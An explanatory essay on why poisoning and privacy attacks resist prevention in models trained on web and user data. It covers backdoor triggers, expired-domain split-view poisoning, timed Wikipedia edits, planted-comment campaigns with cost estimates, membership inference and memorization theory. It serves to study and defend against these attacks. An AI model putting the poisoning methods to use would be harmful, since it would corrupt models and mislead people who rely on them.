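# Why poisoning and privacy attacks are hard to prevent in models trained on user-generated data

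## Poisoning attacks, privacy attacks and the argument that both are hard to prevent

Data poisoning and privacy attacks both work through a machine-learning model's training data. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to change how the trained model behaves. In a privacy attack, an attacker queries a trained model to learn about the people whose data went into it. Large models, such as those behind chatbots, image generators and recommendation feeds, are especially exposed to both because their developers train them on text, pictures and behaviour from many strangers.

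The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since developed defences, mostly by trial and error. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2022 survey by El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, argues that a large model trained on user-generated data cannot be both highly accurate and strongly protected. They revised the survey in 2023 under the title *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*.

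A hypothetical comment on a home-repair forum can illustrate both kinds of attack. Someone posting under a made-up name falsely claims that the Brightwell filter removes all lead from tap water, and tells doubters to contact Anna Weber at 14 Mill Lane. Weber has never visited the forum. A web crawler copies the page, and a developer adds the copy to a training set, which now contains the planted claim and Weber's address.

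### How a large model learns from data

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The number of parameters, d, is also called the dimension, because each setting of the parameters is a point in a d-dimensional space. Training is a search through that space.

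Each training example pairs a context with the word that follows it. The forum comment gives the context "the Brightwell filter removes all" with the word "lead", and the context "Anna Weber at 14" with the word "Mill". A loss function scores the prediction on each pair, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. The loss is about 4.6 if that probability was 0.01, about 0.7 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1.

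Training software then computes a gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that shows how to change the model so as to fit the data better. Each person's data produces its own gradient, and the software moves the parameters according to the average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write this out user by user, where a user is any person or account whose data ends up in the training set, knowingly or not. For N users, let Lₙ(θ) be the loss on user n's data when the parameters have the values θ, and let R(θ) be a penalty that discourages extreme values. Training minimises L₁ + … + L_N + R, and the gradient of that sum is

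(1/N) · (g₁ + … + g_N), where gₙ = N∇Lₙ + ∇R.

In practice, the software averages over a small random batch of data at each step and repeats the step many times. This averaging is the basic operation of training, and an attacker can exploit it. Unless someone filters out the Brightwell comment, it gets the same weight in the average as an honest plumber's advice.

Pretraining, mostly on web data, comes first and takes longest. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant through a set of smaller stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, describes a typical sequence in which people write sample answers for the model to imitate, other people compare pairs of answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind of answer that people preferred. Developers now get a growing share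 of their improvements from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific assessment of that name. Strangers can influence post-training too, since the sample answers and comparisons may come from a large pool of contributors.

### What a poisoner can touch, want and see

A poisoner can influence only the training data, and usually only a small part of it. A forum commenter, for example, can't access the developer's computers but can post text on a page that a crawler will visit. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines the data poisoner as someone who needs no knowledge of the model's internals, only of the corpus that the developer might use. Security researchers call an attacker with so little information a black-box attacker. A white-box attacker knows everything about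 the system, including its parameters, and a gray-box attacker knows some of it, perhaps the architecture but not the parameter values. Black-box poisoners can still train a substitute model, tune the poison on it and rely on the effect carrying over to the developer's model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists this method among the reasons why secrecy about a model is weak protection.

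Poisoners have different goals. Some want to ruin the model for everybody, which Vassilev and colleagues call an availability attack. Others carry out a targeted attack, such as the Brightwell claim, in which the model gives one wrong answer to one kind of question and good answers everywhere else, so that nobody notices. A third group plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. If the commenter had written hundreds of posts in which the phrase "my late uncle's boiler" always came before a recommendation of Brightwell, a model trained on them might later mention the brand when a question about heating contained that phrase. A backdoor is harder to carry out because the attacker must get poison into the training data and afterwards get the trigger into a prompt. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao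 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that handle both text and images, lists whole sentences and even writing styles among the triggers that researchers have used.

Unlike poisoning, malicious prompts act on a trained model and do not change its parameters. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get round the model's restrictions. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will process while answering somebody else. The forum page could carry either poison or an injection, depending on when it is read. If a crawler collects it before training, its content can change the parameters and so affect every later conversation. If a chatbot fetches it while answering a question about water filters, a hidden instruction can distort that answer without changing the parameters. The literature does not always separate these attacks;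 *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* places poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks in one family. The distinction matters for defence because cleaning the training set does not stop a jailbreak, and screening prompts does not undo what training has already put into the parameters.

Unlike outsiders who poison the training data, a developer or supplier can change the model's parameters or training code directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat this as a separate danger and cite a proof that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries would reveal.

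In federated learning, users' devices compute gradients on their own data and send only those gradients to a central server. A malicious device can send any vector, including one that no real text would produce. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine. Much of the mathematics behind the impossibility argument concerns Byzantine participants, who have at least as much freedom as someone who can only write forum comments.

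### What a privacy attacker can learn

A privacy attacker does not need access to the training data. Usually the attacker, like any customer, can only send queries and read the replies, which sometimes include the model's probabilities. If the model is openly released, the attacker can also inspect its parameters.

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce pieces of its training data. For example, someone types "Anna Weber lives at 14" and the model completes the address from a comment it was trained on. This works only if the model stored information specific to that comment, and not only general patterns such as what addresses look like. Researchers call this memorization.

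In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. *AttenMIA* (2026) formally defines the task as estimating, for a given model and example, a variable m that equals 1 if the training set contained the example and 0 if it did not. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so a simple attack treats an unusually low loss as evidence of membership. Revealing membership may harm nobody when the record is a public forum comment, but when it belongs to a patient in a study of a rare disease, membership is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

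Membership inference can also help with extraction, because an address that a model produces may be made up. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes how an attacker has the model generate a large volume of text and then runs a membership test to pick out the passages that come from real training data.

The third aim is to infer traits that nobody stated. Suppose the commenter also mentions the date of the last frost and a half-day at the local school. A capable model may work out the region and guess that the writer has children. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) treats this attribute inference separately from extraction and membership inference, and cites work in which language models inferred age, location and occupation from indirect clues. An attacker can get the same kind of guess by pasting in text that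 was never in any training set. Keeping the comment out of the training data would therefore protect Weber's address but not the commenter's anonymity.

Weber is the person harmed, but she is not a user in the technical sense, because somebody else wrote the comment. El-Mhamdi and colleagues stress that such cases are common: parents discuss a child's health by email, employees leak secrets, and people deliberately publish others' private details (doxxing). Protecting each user's own contributions may therefore leave many people unprotected.

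### The argument from five premises

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' survey combines several observations about how developers train large models with mathematical results about a simpler problem, rather than proving a single theorem about chatbots. The argument has five premises.

1. The data come from anyone and hold secrets. Carefully checked text is too scarce for the best accuracy, so developers turn to what people write online and, in some products, to what they type in private. Part of it comes from fake accounts with an agenda, and part of it is confidential.

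2. High accuracy needs very many parameters, and it needs memorization. The largest models known when the survey appeared had more than a trillion parameters, and accuracy was still rising with size. The survey also cites theoretical work in which the most accurate models are those that fit their training data completely, rare and personal details included.

3. Honest users differ greatly from one another. Asked to finish the sentence "the best water filter is", they will name different brands, and no amount of further data will make them agree. Each person also supplies only a thin sample of what they might have written. This heterogeneity gives a poisoner cover, because an odd contribution may come from an honest person with odd opinions. It also makes individuals recognisable.

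4. Secure training is at least as hard as secure mean estimation. In mean estimation, each user supplies a vector xₙ and the task is to find the average. "Secure" has two senses here. The estimate should be robust, so that an attacker's vectors cannot drag it far from the honest users' average, and private, so that it gives away little about any one person's vector.

5. The error of secure mean estimation grows with heterogeneity and dimension. The survey adapts theorems that set a floor under the error of every possible method. For robustness, the floor rises with the share of attackers and with how widely honest vectors can spread; for privacy, it rises with that spread and with the dimension, and falls as the number of users grows. The spread itself tends to increase with the dimension.

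El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude from these premises that a model cannot be both highly accurate and strongly secure. The first premise implies that the training set includes secrets and data from attackers. The second and third imply that the dimension and the heterogeneity are large, and the fifth implies that the minimum error is high under those conditions.

The fourth premise extends the result from averages to models. Suppose user n's loss is Lₙ(θ) = ‖θ − xₙ‖², the squared distance between the parameters and the user's vector, and there is no penalty R. The total loss is smallest where its gradient, 2·Σ(θ − xₙ), equals zero, which happens exactly when θ is the average of the xₙ. Computing an average is therefore a special case of training a model. A method that could train every kind of model securely could also compute averages securely, so any impossibility result for averages also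 applies to training in general.

### What the survey's authors concluded

In their survey, El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply their conclusion to photographs, voice recordings and records of what people click, as well as to text. These data also come from users, have many dimensions and differ from person to person, and companies use them to train the systems that recommend videos and target advertisements. They warn that as long as developers compete on accuracy, their models will become easier to manipulate and easier to probe for secrets.

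The authors have little faith in repairs after the fact, which they call "alchemical fixes". Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that people will later type, and a fix made by hand for one model may be missing from the next. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, cleaner dataset) often improves behaviour, but it guarantees nothing about what the model learned during pretraining.

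Their recommendations are accordingly drastic. The 2022 version calls for a moratorium on the large-scale development, deployment and commercialization of such models in both the public and private sectors, and condemns rushed deployment in particular. The revised version recommends that regulators presume a large model breaks the law, such as European data-protection law, until its developer shows otherwise, much as makers of aircraft and medicines must obtain approval before they sell. It also recommends that researchers develop definitions of privacy that cover people like Weber, ways to certify that an account belongs to a real and distinct person, and large public datasets of trustworthy human judgments.

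The word "impossible" in both titles refers to guarantees. Under the theorems, no method can guarantee a small error against every possible attacker and for every possible group of honest users. The claim in the 2022 version's abstract is more guarded, and is only that current knowledge suggests an incompatibility. This is a trade-off, and it does not mean that someone will break every model. A developer can keep the accuracy and go without the guarantee, and the model may do well for years if nobody attacks it competently. Or the developer can give up some accuracy for more security by using fewer parameters, adding noise during training or keeping to a smaller, vetted corpus. Dropping the home-repair forum would remove the Brightwell claim and Anna Weber's address from the training set, but it would also remove the forum's sound advice about leaking taps.

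## Training data that anyone can write

The first premise of the argument is that developers train on strangers' text because they cannot get enough text from anyone else. El-Mhamdi and colleagues support this premise with rough word counts. The English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words. The world's 100 million or so books, at 100,000 words each, have about 10 trillion, but they consider most books unverified too, citing the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which once listed homosexuality as a mental illness. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce roughly 10¹⁵ words in ten years, which is a hundred times as much as all the books and 250,000 times as much as Wikipedia. (They give the latter as "a million times", which does not follow from their own figures.) Much of this text is in emails and private messages that no web crawler can reach, so the estimate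 also explains why a company with access to such messages might want to train on them.

Demand for text grew faster than anyone's ability to check it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation that a model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens to use its computing budget best, more than ten times what developers then used for models of that size. Developers accepted unchecked data because large networks tolerate many random errors, such as wrong labels, and noisy data sometimes even helps them with unfamiliar inputs. But a poisoner who chooses the errors deliberately can cause damage with far fewer of them.

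The survey's main example is Google's 2022 language model PaLM. Half of its training data was social media conversations, 27% was web pages, 13% was books and 4% was Wikipedia. The corpus had 780 billion tokens, according to a description quoted in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), so the conversations came to about 390 billion. Developers outside Google also used social media. The conversational part of the corpus in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) came mainly from Reddit, and its builders removed conversations that a toxicity detector scored at 0.5 or more. Such a detector is not designed to catch false claims, so it would probably miss a polite lie about water filters.

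More recent open corpora depend mostly on general web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the sources of its pool of training text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 9.67 billion of the 9.97 billion documents, or 97%, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 6.67 million, or 0.067%. The final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens drawn from this pool is 76.1% Common Crawl, 13.6% academic PDFs and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks. For the previous version of the model, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts the web's share at over 95% of about 3.9 trillion tokens.

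Repeating the better sources would not close the gap. The Olmo 3 developers avoided using any source more than about four to seven times, because a model learns little from further repeats. Seven copies of the pool's encyclopedic text would total about 26 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the final mix.

The developers filtered the web pages heavily, starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Rules about blocked addresses, length, symbols, repetition and language removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates cut the rest by three quarters. This left about 9.7 billion documents, 4% of the original. A classifier then scored each page for quality by comparing it with examples of good text, some from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true or who wrote it, so a well-spelled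 page of false advice about water filters could pass them all.

These figures support the claim that developers depend on unvetted text, at least for general language models. But they don't show that an attacker can change all of it, since Common Crawl also contains newspaper articles and manufacturers' manuals, which a stranger cannot easily rewrite. The risk of poisoning depends on how much of the crawl an outsider can alter, and at what cost.

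### Expired web addresses and timed edits

Carlini and colleagues looked for ways to guarantee that poisoned data ends up in a dataset, which earlier research had mostly assumed would happen. They began with image datasets such as LAION-400M. Because of copyright, privacy and storage concerns, its publisher distributes a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures, and anyone training on the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. A domain name's registration expires if its owner stops paying, and somebody else can then buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the downloader gets a different picture from the one the publisher saw.

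"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that 60 dollars a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, and the same share of COYO-700M. Both datasets are lists of links to pictures, and some of the links point to expired domains that anyone can buy. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

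They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. Because an attacker cannot alter the captions in the published list, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, at addresses whose captions already suited their purpose. They then trained a model to match pictures to captions, and in 60% of trials it gave the targeted picture the wrong label they had chosen.

Wikipedia calls for a different method, because its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers, however, do not train on the live site. They download a snapshot, which Wikipedia produced on the 1st and 20th of each month by copying articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. An edit that is present at the moment of copying stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it five minutes later. The attacker therefore needs to know when the software will copy a given article. If tᵢ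 is that time and t₀ is the start of the snapshot, the previous snapshot gives a good estimate:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev).

Each Wikipedia article is copied about as long after the start of a snapshot as it was last time, so an attacker can predict when it will be copied. These predictions were mostly right to within about half an hour. An attacker who edits too early gives editors time to undo the change, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, with the best timing, malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles would end up in the snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Their median was higher than the English figure, at 8.2%, partly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and so have more predictable schedules.

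They made no edits themselves, and they expect that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive addresses would keep a real attacker well below those figures. A developer may also use an old snapshot. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, but its encyclopedic text dates from March 2023. An attacker would have had to make the edits by then, without knowing that anyone would choose that snapshot.

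Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains this way. In one older dataset they found a single suspicious domain, whose new owner was serving advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found none. Six of the datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a picture has changed. Common Crawl has no equivalent protection because nobody has a trusted original of the web to compare a page with.

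### Fake accounts and ratings

An attacker can also work through ordinary accounts on other people's sites. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. Such accounts can write, like and share posts, and recommendation systems use the likes and shares as training data. A group that controls many accounts can therefore teach the system that people enjoy a certain video just by liking and sharing it. Recommendation and advertising systems have no vetted alternative to this data, because they have to learn how users behave.

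Ratings can also determine which text a language model learns from. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), when the developers of OLMo 2 chose code from the hosting site GitHub, they kept only projects with at least two stars, which are marks of approval that any account can give. This rule is easy to apply and removes many abandoned projects, but an attacker with two spare accounts could satisfy it. Post-training also uses ratings, which people give by comparing pairs of answers.

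### How many planted comments would reach a training set

The simplest way to get text into a training corpus is to post a comment on a web page, as the Brightwell commenter did. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a random page would end up in a corpus. Its method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities: that the page accepts comments, that the comment remains after software reduces the page to plain text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

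For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found traces of comment software on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments on those pages with planted questions and answers averaging about 37 words. The text extractor used for Olmo 3's web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. For the third, they applied the Olmo 3 project's filters one after another, and 5.5% of the pages passed. The table applies these rates to 100,000 pages.

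| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comment software | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The overall probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

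Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus at a rate of 0.13%, or about 167,000 at 0.15%. Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 times (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)). Commercial spammers already automate posting with the kind of browser software that Graf and colleagues have in mind, and 6,300 comments is a modest campaign for them.

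The calculation generously assumes that an attacker can post on every page with comment software. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages let visitors post without an account. That total is larger than the entire sample behind the 3.4%, so the two sets of figures are not fully consistent. If about 23% of the pages with comment software in the main sample were also open to visitors without an account, an attacker who never registered would have to try more than 800,000 pages.

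Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real websites, for ethical reasons, so several obstacles remain untested. They were able to post comments on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, but they used default settings that allowed anonymous posts. Many real sites have spam filters or moderators, and a crawled page doesn't show whether a site has either. The researchers also inserted their planted comments into pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so they did not account for site owners deleting comments before the crawler's next visit. The filtering rates come from a single open project, and a commercial developer may filter more strictly or remove comments altogether.

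The paper also compares its result with Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 pool. The 0.13% of Common Crawl documents would be more than the 0.067% of documents that Wikipedia contributes, but only if an attacker tried every page in the crawl. For a smaller campaign, the success rate per page matters more than this comparison.

The filters judge whole pages, and a short comment changes a page very little. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their natural comments, a difference they did not consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but the pass rate did not clearly improve. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Removing duplicates would not necessarily catch a comment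 posted many times either. The Olmo 3 developers cut repeated passages only if they were at least 500 bytes long, and a 37-word comment takes up a little over 200 bytes.

Advertisements, which also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, turned out to be useless for this purpose. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl does not run it. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but usually with a frame whose content the page cannot access. About 6% contained text, none of it written by an advertiser.

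Some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages before training, to turn messy text into clean prose. To test whether poison survives this, Graf and colleagues took poisoned pages that had already passed the filters and had a small OpenAI model rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and planted claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Harmful answers survived in 70% of documents, but the trigger phrase meant to elicit them survived in only 6.7%.

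The 250-document backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and rewriting removes almost all poison of that kind. If a developer rephrased every page, about 21,000 such documents would have to pass the filters for 250 to remain. Rewriting removes only about a third of the copies of a claim in fluent English, such as the one about the Brightwell filter. Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments of this sort, and the models leaned towards the planted claims, though less after post-training.

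### Poisoning campaigns outside the laboratory

People already publish false text to try to influence AI systems, but the effects that journalists and researchers have documented so far are mostly on chatbots that search the web while answering. Such a chatbot can repeat false claims from a page that went online an hour ago, and removing the page from its search results solves the problem.

Propaganda is the most serious case. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, describes a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian disinformation. Follow-up work by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite domains associated with the network. A citation shows that the chatbot found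 the page, which is a success for the propagandist. But we can't tell from a citation whether the network's articles entered a training set, or whether the model would repeat their claims with search switched off.

The other campaigns are protests. In January 2026 a group whose members reportedly work for large American AI companies launched Poison Fountain. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as an attempt to damage models on a large scale. The group, which considers machine intelligence a threat to humanity, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. A crawler that follows the links collects an almost endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Nobody has shown that this code has affected a model, and developers may be able to recognise and discard it.

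A Reddit forum called r/poisonai has had more visible success. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the forum started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members invent absurd stories and discuss them as if they were real. Their favourite was that President Trump had died of rabies after a bite from Vice President Vance. In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo presented this story as fact in its AI-generated results (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*).

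blue News' *Trump stirbt an Tollwut* ("Trump dies of rabies") traces the story from Reddit to WKNA News, an automated website that poses as a local broadcaster in West Virginia. The site turned the joke into a news article, which DuckDuckGo's AI then cited as evidence. The AI search of Brave, a browser company, was misled by the same article. DuckDuckGo soon removed the false answers, which would have been much harder if the story had been in a model's parameters. A planted claim can also gain a more respectable source before a crawler collects it, and a filter that excluded Reddit comments would not have caught this article.

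According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, protesters are unlikely to do much harm to the big commercial models, since companies clean and review their data before training. The article says the danger is greater for specialised systems in hospitals and banks, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. This is plausible, but there is not enough public evidence to confirm it. The rabies story was easy to spot because it was ridiculous and everyone could see the answer. A successful backdoor would have no visible effect until somebody typed its trigger, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a more conspicuous attack.

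### Missing authors and other people's secrets

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe training as a sum over users, each with their own data, and say that in most applications one can trace each piece of data to whoever provided it. That is reasonable for a phone keyboard or a video platform, where people log in, but much less so for a web crawl. A crawled document has an address and a date, but the page may combine one person's article with comments by forty others, and the extractor merges them into one block of text. Commenters may invent names, and one person may write under many. Removing duplicates can obscure the origin further. When the Olmo 3 developers found several near-identical copies of a page, they kept the most recently crawled one, which may well not be the original.

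A single poisoner could write all 6,300 comments in Graf and colleagues' scenario, but in the corpus they would be scattered over thousands of pages with nothing to connect them. A developer could not limit how much any one author contributes without first identifying the authors.

The crawl also contains private information, often written by someone other than the person it concerns. The Olmo 3 developers looked for such information in PDFs they had gathered from openly accessible pages, mainly on academic sites. They used language models to find documents that contained government identity numbers, logins or the like, or that linked medical, employment or similar details to a named person. From these, they removed more than 7 million documents, or 4.9% of the collection, that were of a type not meant for the public, such as bank statements.

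The rule depends on the type of document, because a research article names its authors and their employers for good reason. A forum thread is also meant for the public, so the rule would probably leave Anna Weber's address in the corpus. Even if the developer agreed to delete everything Weber had written, the address would remain, because it is in somebody else's comment.

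## Model size and memorization

The second premise is that a highly accurate model needs very many parameters and must memorize its training data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues support the claim about size with the growth of models up to 2023, when the largest one reported, the recommendation system Persia, had more than 100 trillion parameters. They also give an estimate in the style of Alan Turing. The human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, so even if conversation depends on only 1% of them, a program that converses as well as a person needs 10¹³ parameters. They equate the most accurate models' complete fit to their training data with memorization.

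A model can have many parameters, fit its training data perfectly, memorize individual examples, or repeat them word for word. These are separate properties, and evidence that a model has one is often weak evidence that it has another.

### Size, fit, memorization and repetition

The number of parameters limits how much a model can store but does not determine what it stores. A model fits its training data perfectly, which researchers call interpolation, when it gives the right answer on every training example. It can do this without memorizing the examples if they follow a rule. For example, a model that has learned to add can fit a thousand sums perfectly, and would have got any one of them right without training on it.

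Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this idea into a definition. For a learning algorithm A, a dataset S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[model trained on S predicts yᵢ] − Pr[model trained on S without example i predicts yᵢ].

Suppose a model completes "Anna Weber lives at 14" with "Mill Lane" in 90% of training runs that include the forum comment and in 1% of runs that leave it out. The comment's score is 0.89, so the model has memorized it. For "the capital of France is", any single web page has a score close to zero because thousands of other pages give the same answer.

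A model can also memorize training data without fitting all of it. Feldman cites an experiment in which other researchers gave random labels to the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and a neural network learned all but 9% of the labels. Random labels follow no rule, so the network must have memorized the ones it got right.

A model may also store an example without repeating it. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained some models for which a membership test scored 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. They could not extract any training passage word for word from those models. Conversely, a correct output doesn't prove memorization, since a model that correctly gives 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it.

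Some of what a model stores may not show in its ordinary replies. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained openly released models further, rewarding them for reconstructing a given passage. The models reconstructed passages from their original training data more easily than unseen ones. On a difficult set of Wikipedia passages, this method ranked a training passage above an unseen one 60.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the best method that left the parameters unchanged and 50% for random guessing.

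### Why rare cases have to be memorized

Feldman's argument starts from the fact that a dataset contains many kinds of case, such as photographs of one species of bird from below. In long-tailed data, a few kinds are common and a great many are rare, so many kinds appear exactly once in a training set. Feldman calls these examples singletons. When a singleton's correct answer can't be inferred from the rest of the data, storing the answer improves accuracy only if cases of that kind come up again. A single example isn't enough to determine whether they will, so an algorithm that ignores singletons also loses the useful ones.

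A hypothetical home-repair assistant learns from 1,000 answered questions. Half of the questions people ask are about common problems such as dripping taps. A quarter are about 250 uncommon boilers, each accounting for one question in 1,000. The last quarter are about 25,000 rare problems, each accounting for one question in 100,000. If there are K kinds of question, each with frequency p, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once among n examples is K · n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

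| Kind of question | Number of kinds | Frequency of each | Expected singletons | Future questions they cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon boilers | 250 | 1 in 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |
| Oddities | 25,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 248 | 0.25% |

An algorithm that memorized none of the 340 singletons, and could not predict their answers otherwise, would get an additional 9.5% or so of all future questions wrong. It could avoid nearly all of those errors by memorizing only the 92 boilers, but in the training data they look just like the 248 oddities.

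Feldman proved a general version of this. If τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in the training set, then

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons answered wrongly).

In the home-repair example, τ₁ is about 0.00028, so each forgotten singleton adds 0.028 percentage points to the error. Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and each one the algorithm fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the error. With ten possible answers, an algorithm that guesses on the singletons will get some right by luck. Its total added error is about 7 percentage points, on top of the roughly 15% that even the best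 algorithm would get wrong.

The theorem compares algorithms that learn from the same data and assumes that the other examples don't reveal the answer. Later experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang support the theory. Removing memorized examples from standard image collections made the resulting models significantly less accurate, and some of the lost accuracy was on test images that closely resembled a removed example.

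Other researchers found that certain training techniques reduced a network's ability to learn random labels without greatly reducing its accuracy on true ones. They concluded that learning does not need memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly while getting at most 78% of new cases right. Such a large gap suggests that the networks had memorized many of the true labels.

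### Why irrelevant details are stored too

Feldman's theorem implies that a model must store the label of an odd picture, such as "plane", but not that it must store what was in the background. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks an accurate model must contain nearly all the information in a large share of its training examples, including information irrelevant to the task.

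One of the paper's tasks is a simplified form of next-word prediction. Each kind of text has its own hidden string of d random bits. A training example gives the kind and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point. The trained model then gets the same string, cut off at another random point, and must predict the next bit. Suppose the training set has one example of some kind, 600 bits long. A test question might stop after 20 bits or after 450. Since the bits are random, the model can't infer any of them from the others, so it has to store all 600.

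For a single example without errors, Brown and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm whose error is within ε of the lowest achievable error must store on average at least

((d + 1)/2) · (1 − h(2ε)) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the model has to store about 430 of the roughly 500 bits in an average example. If random errors have flipped some of the bits, the model has to store the errors too, because a single example doesn't show which bits are wrong.

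Their other task is to assign examples to clusters. Each cluster has a few fixed features, and coin flips decide the rest. With 1,000 clusters and 10,000 yes-or-no features, the difficult case they analyse would have roughly 350 fixed features per cluster. Two examples from the same cluster then agree on about 5,175 features, and two unrelated ones on about 5,000, give or take 50. This difference is large enough for the model to find the right cluster among 1,000. If the model had kept only 1,000 of the features, the two numbers would be about 518 and 500, give or take 16, and many wrong clusters would match at least as well. The model therefore needs most of the features, even though coin flips decide about 96% of them.

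Brown and colleagues measure this storage as I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P), where X is the training data, M is the model, P is the true distribution behind the data and H is uncertainty in bits. This is how much someone who already knew every general pattern could learn about the training data from the model. For both tasks, it grows at least in proportion to n·d, the size in bits of the whole training set.

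A single comment about a rare boiler fault doesn't show which detail is useful. It may be the model number, the frost the night before or the hardness of the local water. If the comment also mentions Anna Weber's address, nothing in the data marks the address as irrelevant to the fault. In tasks that depend on such rare examples, an accurate model must store unique details about individuals, which are often the most sensitive.

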